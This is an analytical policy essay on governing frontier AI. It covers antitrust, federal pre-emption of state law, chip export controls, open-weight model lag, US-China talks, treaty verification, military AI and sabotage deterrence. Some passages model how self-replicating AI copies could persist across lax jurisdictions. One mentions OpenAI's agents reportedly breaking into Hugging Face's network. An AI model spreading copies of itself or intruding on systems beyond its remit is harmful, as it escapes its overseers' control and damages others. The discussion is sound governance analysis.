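A rule can be good even if it serves the interests of the companies that support it. In the race model, a common safety standard benefits the leader because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead, and the public benefits for the same reason. It matters more who a rule burdens. A 60-day wait before using a new model to build its successor falls mainly on the few developers that build the strongest models, while a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute also falls on companies far behind them. Congress could accept the wait and reject the threshold, though a higher threshold would become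 outdated sooner as training methods improve.

### Antitrust law

If competition keeps companies from slowing down alone and Congress won't make them, they could agree among themselves to do it, but American antitrust law makes this difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks very much like one. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

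A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and left that question to Congress. Encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies either, unless a law authorizes the agreement. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and they could face antitrust claims if they also discussed release dates.

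There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American car manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing on when to install it. The manufacturers settled without admitting guilt. An agreement on the pace of AI development could likewise slow safety improvements along with other work, and customers would find it hard to tell whether it had. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

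Existing law lets companies publish what they learn from accidents, develop common tests and admit the same evaluators, provided each decides for itself when to train and release its models. They can also lobby together for a binding rule. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower option, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

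Armstrong and colleagues suggest that mergers are the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In the table above, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 60 per cent to zero when enmity is 1 and nobody's ability is known. But a merged company would have more power over customers and regulators, and a fault in its models would spread further. A legal waiting period is a better way to relieve competitive pressure because the companies stay separate.

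### Federal pre-emption of state law

Congress can also override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, argues that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most and may drive services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

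A federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states from passing stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. A large developer cannot easily give up customers in New York or California, so one strict state can raise standards across the country for all competitors at once. A floor preserves that possibility, which a ceiling removes, and also stops developers from playing lax states off against strict ones.

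Attempts to impose a federal ceiling on state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The threat of pre-emption can evidently weaken a state law even without an act of Congress.

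In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If such a ban took effect in early 2027 and covered the Illinois audits, those audits could not begin until 2030. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah. At the four-month doubling pace, three years is nine doublings, or a factor of about 500.

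Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not yet published the full text. Amodei, in passages that thezvi quotes, also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the federal law. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children while the federal government handles national and international risks, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports.

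Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau and colleagues think the states may still move faster. A federal floor would work in either case. If Congress acted, every developer in the country would face the same minimum requirements. States could add to them without waiting for Congress if the federal rules were too weak or too slow.

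## Can these rules hold when states compete?

A federal minimum standard would bind AI developers in the United States but not in China. If Congress made American companies wait 90 days before using a new model, they would immediately lose 90 days of work. The lower risk of disaster would benefit every country, including those that imposed no wait. Each government therefore has a reason to leave restraint to the others.

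### When a country gains by acting alone

Suppose a rule costs a country C and prevents expected worldwide harm of D from its own developers' systems. The country would have suffered a share h of that harm. Foreign developers may fill the gap and cause a fraction λ of the harm anyway. The rule pays for the country by itself when

h(1 − λ)D > C

The table uses a cost of $20 billion and a worldwide harm of $100 billion.

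| Situation | Share of harm at home | Share that foreign systems cause anyway | Benefit at home | Worth the cost alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country, nobody fills the gap | 25% | 0 | $25 billion | Yes |
| Large country, foreign developers fill half the gap | 25% | 50% | $12.5 billion | No |
| Small country, nobody fills the gap | 4% | 0 | $4 billion | No |
| Small country, harm mostly local | 80% | 50% | $40 billion | Yes |

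If two large countries adopt the rule together and outsiders fill only a tenth of the gap, each receives $45 billion in benefits at a cost of $20 billion, although neither would have gained by adopting the rule first.

Some harms are local, such as a fault in the agents a country's hospitals use or a telephone company's agent that hides customers' rights. A country that prevents these harms gets most of the benefit itself, which is why countries license medicines without waiting for a treaty. A self-spreading system or an engineered pandemic would cross borders, so a country acting alone to prevent one gets less of the benefit.

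AI developers who trail the leader partly learn from it, for example by training their models on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, but if followers depend on such material, slowing the leader also slows them. Foreign developers would then make up for less of the lost progress than opponents of restraint often assume.

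Restraint is also easier for a country with a large lead. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned them. The United States had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, which poorer countries could have made more easily than nuclear weapons. The American lead in AI is much smaller, perhaps only months.

### How far each kind of rule crosses borders

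A court can enforce liability against a foreign developer that has property or income within its reach. Otherwise it depends on other countries to enforce the judgment, and they may refuse. German and Japanese courts generally do not enforce punitive damages, so Weil's proposal to charge for near misses would have limited effect there. The EU's product liability directive partly solves the problem by making the importer liable when the manufacturer is outside the Union. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no sales income to seize, but local businesses that use the model can still owe damages.

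Suing a foreign government is harder still. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American said that Ethiopia had infected his home computer in Maryland with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that Ethiopia was immune because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. A government that sent an AI agent from its own territory could use the same defence.

A state can apply licensing rules to foreign developers that want access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model there. Because training is expensive, a developer will usually train one model for the whole world, so a European rule about training can also protect customers elsewhere. Rules about how a product behaves towards its users spread less easily because the developer can turn a feature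 on in Europe and off elsewhere.

A developer can also keep its model out of a market. In 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model excluded people and companies based in the EU. Staying out costs a developer more when the market is larger, so a small country's licensing rules have little influence on foreign developers.

Limits on self-replication depend on every country that hosts machines. Suppose an unauthorized copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors in countries that remove copies quickly and 2 in countries that do not. If the successors land on machines at random, the population of copies shrinks as long as fewer than a third of the machines are in the slow countries. If the copies can find those countries and stay there, the population doubles every generation, however quickly other countries remove copies. Existing cybercrime treaties help police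 exchange evidence, but they don't oblige a country to remove copies from its machines within hours.

Compute rules need agreement from the fewest countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and American companies design them. Japan supplies other essential equipment, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. These five governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips without China's consent. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their export rules in 2023, after the United States did.

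### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed the policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, and presume they will refuse applications for anything faster. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely.

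In November, the government tightened the rules again. It restricted remote access through foreign data centres and now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. According to the National Law Review, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

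The same rule formally repealed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight point out that the repeal removed a control on exporting model weights. The United States has therefore strengthened its control over chips, which are heavy and easy to count, while giving up a rule on weights, which a thief can copy over a network.

Evasion was a main reason for the November rule. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The companies may not have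 smuggled the chips, since they could have rented them abroad when the rules did not clearly forbid it.

The controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and, more roughly, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. However, running many copies of a model still takes many chips.

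Critics say the controls push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang argued while running Nvidia, which stood to profit, that the United States would benefit from selling more chips there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it develops its own chips, and thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The weak orders fit the critics' account, since a country short of chips would normally buy all it could get. Supporters can reply that China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for his company than money.

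Both sides may be right over different periods. China cannot quickly replace the chips it is denied, so the controls probably slow it for now. If the controls also speed up China's own chip industry, the five supplier countries will eventually lose the influence that any international compute rule depends on.

A longer American lead might not make American developers more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if controls doubled both the lead and the enmity between rivals, the leader's safety level would be unchanged.

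### The four-month gap

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored about 152, while GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored about 159. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap was three months.

The gap may be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, partly because some companies may host open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking and related skills at six to seven months in October.

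This lag limits what a national licence can achieve. Suppose the United States refuses to license a model because it is too good at finding flaws in software. If the trend holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills about half a year later. The refusal still helps if defenders use that time. Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A licensing agency could therefore let hospitals and software companies use a refused model under supervision to repair their systems. Simply keeping the model off the market would leave them no better prepared when a similar open model arrives.

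The gap also limits how long companies can wait. The 60-to-90-day delay that Anthropic wants Congress to impose would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead if foreign developers kept working at their usual pace.

A government could forbid businesses to use unlicensed foreign models, and Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models. Such a ban would affect which systems spread among law-abiding companies, but criminals would ignore it. It would also take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models.

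### What governments have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which limits what either country may build. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

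On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi Jinping called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

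The chip dispute could undo this progress. Washington announced its new export rule only days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China also controls materials that chip makers need, such as gallium and germanium. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

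The incident channel is modest but useful. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network in July instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing would have seen an attack from American servers, and for about a week even OpenAI could not have explained it. A warning through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if the company tells its government quickly, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules such as New York's 72-hour deadline.

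China already has something close to a deployment licence. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require developers of influential services offered to the public, which can include agents, to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment focuses heavily on political content, so approval is weaker evidence of whether a system could escape control. The rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, so they leave the same gap for internal use as most Western laws.

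The United Nations has created forums for discussing AI, but they have no power to impose limits. In August 2025, the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members.

### What inspectors could check

A binding limit would need some way to catch cheating. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty with such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, under monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about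 five years to reach the limit, so a single unmonitored group poses little danger. The limit is strict, since training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many operations.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how inspectors could check the chips a country has declared. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare their records with the training the owner had reported. If 1 per cent of the chips had done forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The method cannot find chips the inspectors do not know about.

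Nuclear arms control is a hopeful comparison because bombs need uranium or plutonium, and the large plants that produce them are hard to hide, as are large data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect within a month if a country diverts enough unused weapons-grade material for a bomb. But 100,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, so monthly visits would be far too slow. Instruments would have to monitor the chips continuously.

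Model weights are more like germs. A small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with equipment that also makes vaccines, and a stolen sample can multiply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. A treaty that required countries to delete a dangerous model would have the same weakness, because a country could restore the model from one hidden copy.

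A country could also gain more by cheating on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. When two countries each have thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones change little. A few months of secret AI training could matter much more if the resulting model sped up further research, and the advantage would be greatest when everyone else was obeying the treaty. Countries that fear losing control of such a model have less reason to cheat, since they would be the first to suffer. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when governments all believe in the danger than when one of them expects a decisive advantage.

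The risk that copies will return to the country that released them may not be enough to enforce a ban on releasing self-replicating systems. One case is NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers aimed it at Ukraine in 2017 despite the risk to Russian companies, some of which it hit as it spread around the world. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

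### Military use

Civil AI laws usually exempt armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Such systems don't need a deployment licence, and state immunity protects their users from many lawsuits. An army can also give its own projects priority for chips. It will mostly copy the systems that help it to win, whether or not they would be safe for civilian use.

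The products of this separate selection can still reach civilians. In 2017, the WannaCry program disrupted British hospitals using a method of breaking into Windows that the American NSA had developed and then lost to thieves. A military AI system could spread in the same way if its weights were stolen, and it would keep its abilities and habits.

Governments have made some promises about military use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent says that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen. He first said their agreement covered "any military decisions" by AI, but later said that no "major military operation" would start without a person involved. The second version would leave out smaller attacks, including most individual drone strikes and computer break-ins. It is also unclear what a person would have to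 do to count as involved. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each and may do little more than agree.

Compliance would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval during an inspection can attack without it after a software update. Countries began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

### Deterrence by sabotage

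If treaties cannot restrain states, fear of sabotage might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI. It would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded, first through spying and cyberattacks on training runs, then by bombing data centres if these failed. Since every country could expect this, none would try to gain such power. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compare it with nuclear deterrence.

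They recommend making the threat of attacks on AI projects more stable. Governments would say in advance which projects they would attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let others inspect some of their work. The threat would have an advantage over a treaty without inspections because it would not require countries to trust each other.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is seriously flawed because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is easy to recognize, while here a country would have to attack first, based on a judgment about what a rival's computers might soon produce. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments could miss a breakthrough in training methods that didn't require an unusual number of chips, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his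 co-authors expect spies inside the laboratories to find what satellites can't detect. Spying may work against a company with thousands of employees, but spies' reports are a weak basis for deciding to bomb another country.

Sabotage may also only delay a developer. The Stuxnet program destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A developer that keeps backups could likewise resume a damaged training run. Once it has finished the model and copied it to many sites, destroying one data centre changes little. A government that believed the threat was real would therefore feel pressure to strike early.

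The threat could also favour the most secretive projects, much as the excessive penalties Lo and Zhao describe favour systems that hide. A government that expects attacks on large, visible data centres has reason to bury them or spread the work over many small sites, where it would be harder for inspectors to find. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND also doubt that the scheme would be stable. Governments could at least reduce the danger of a mistaken attack by explaining suspicious activity to each other, and Washington and Beijing could start by using the incident channel.
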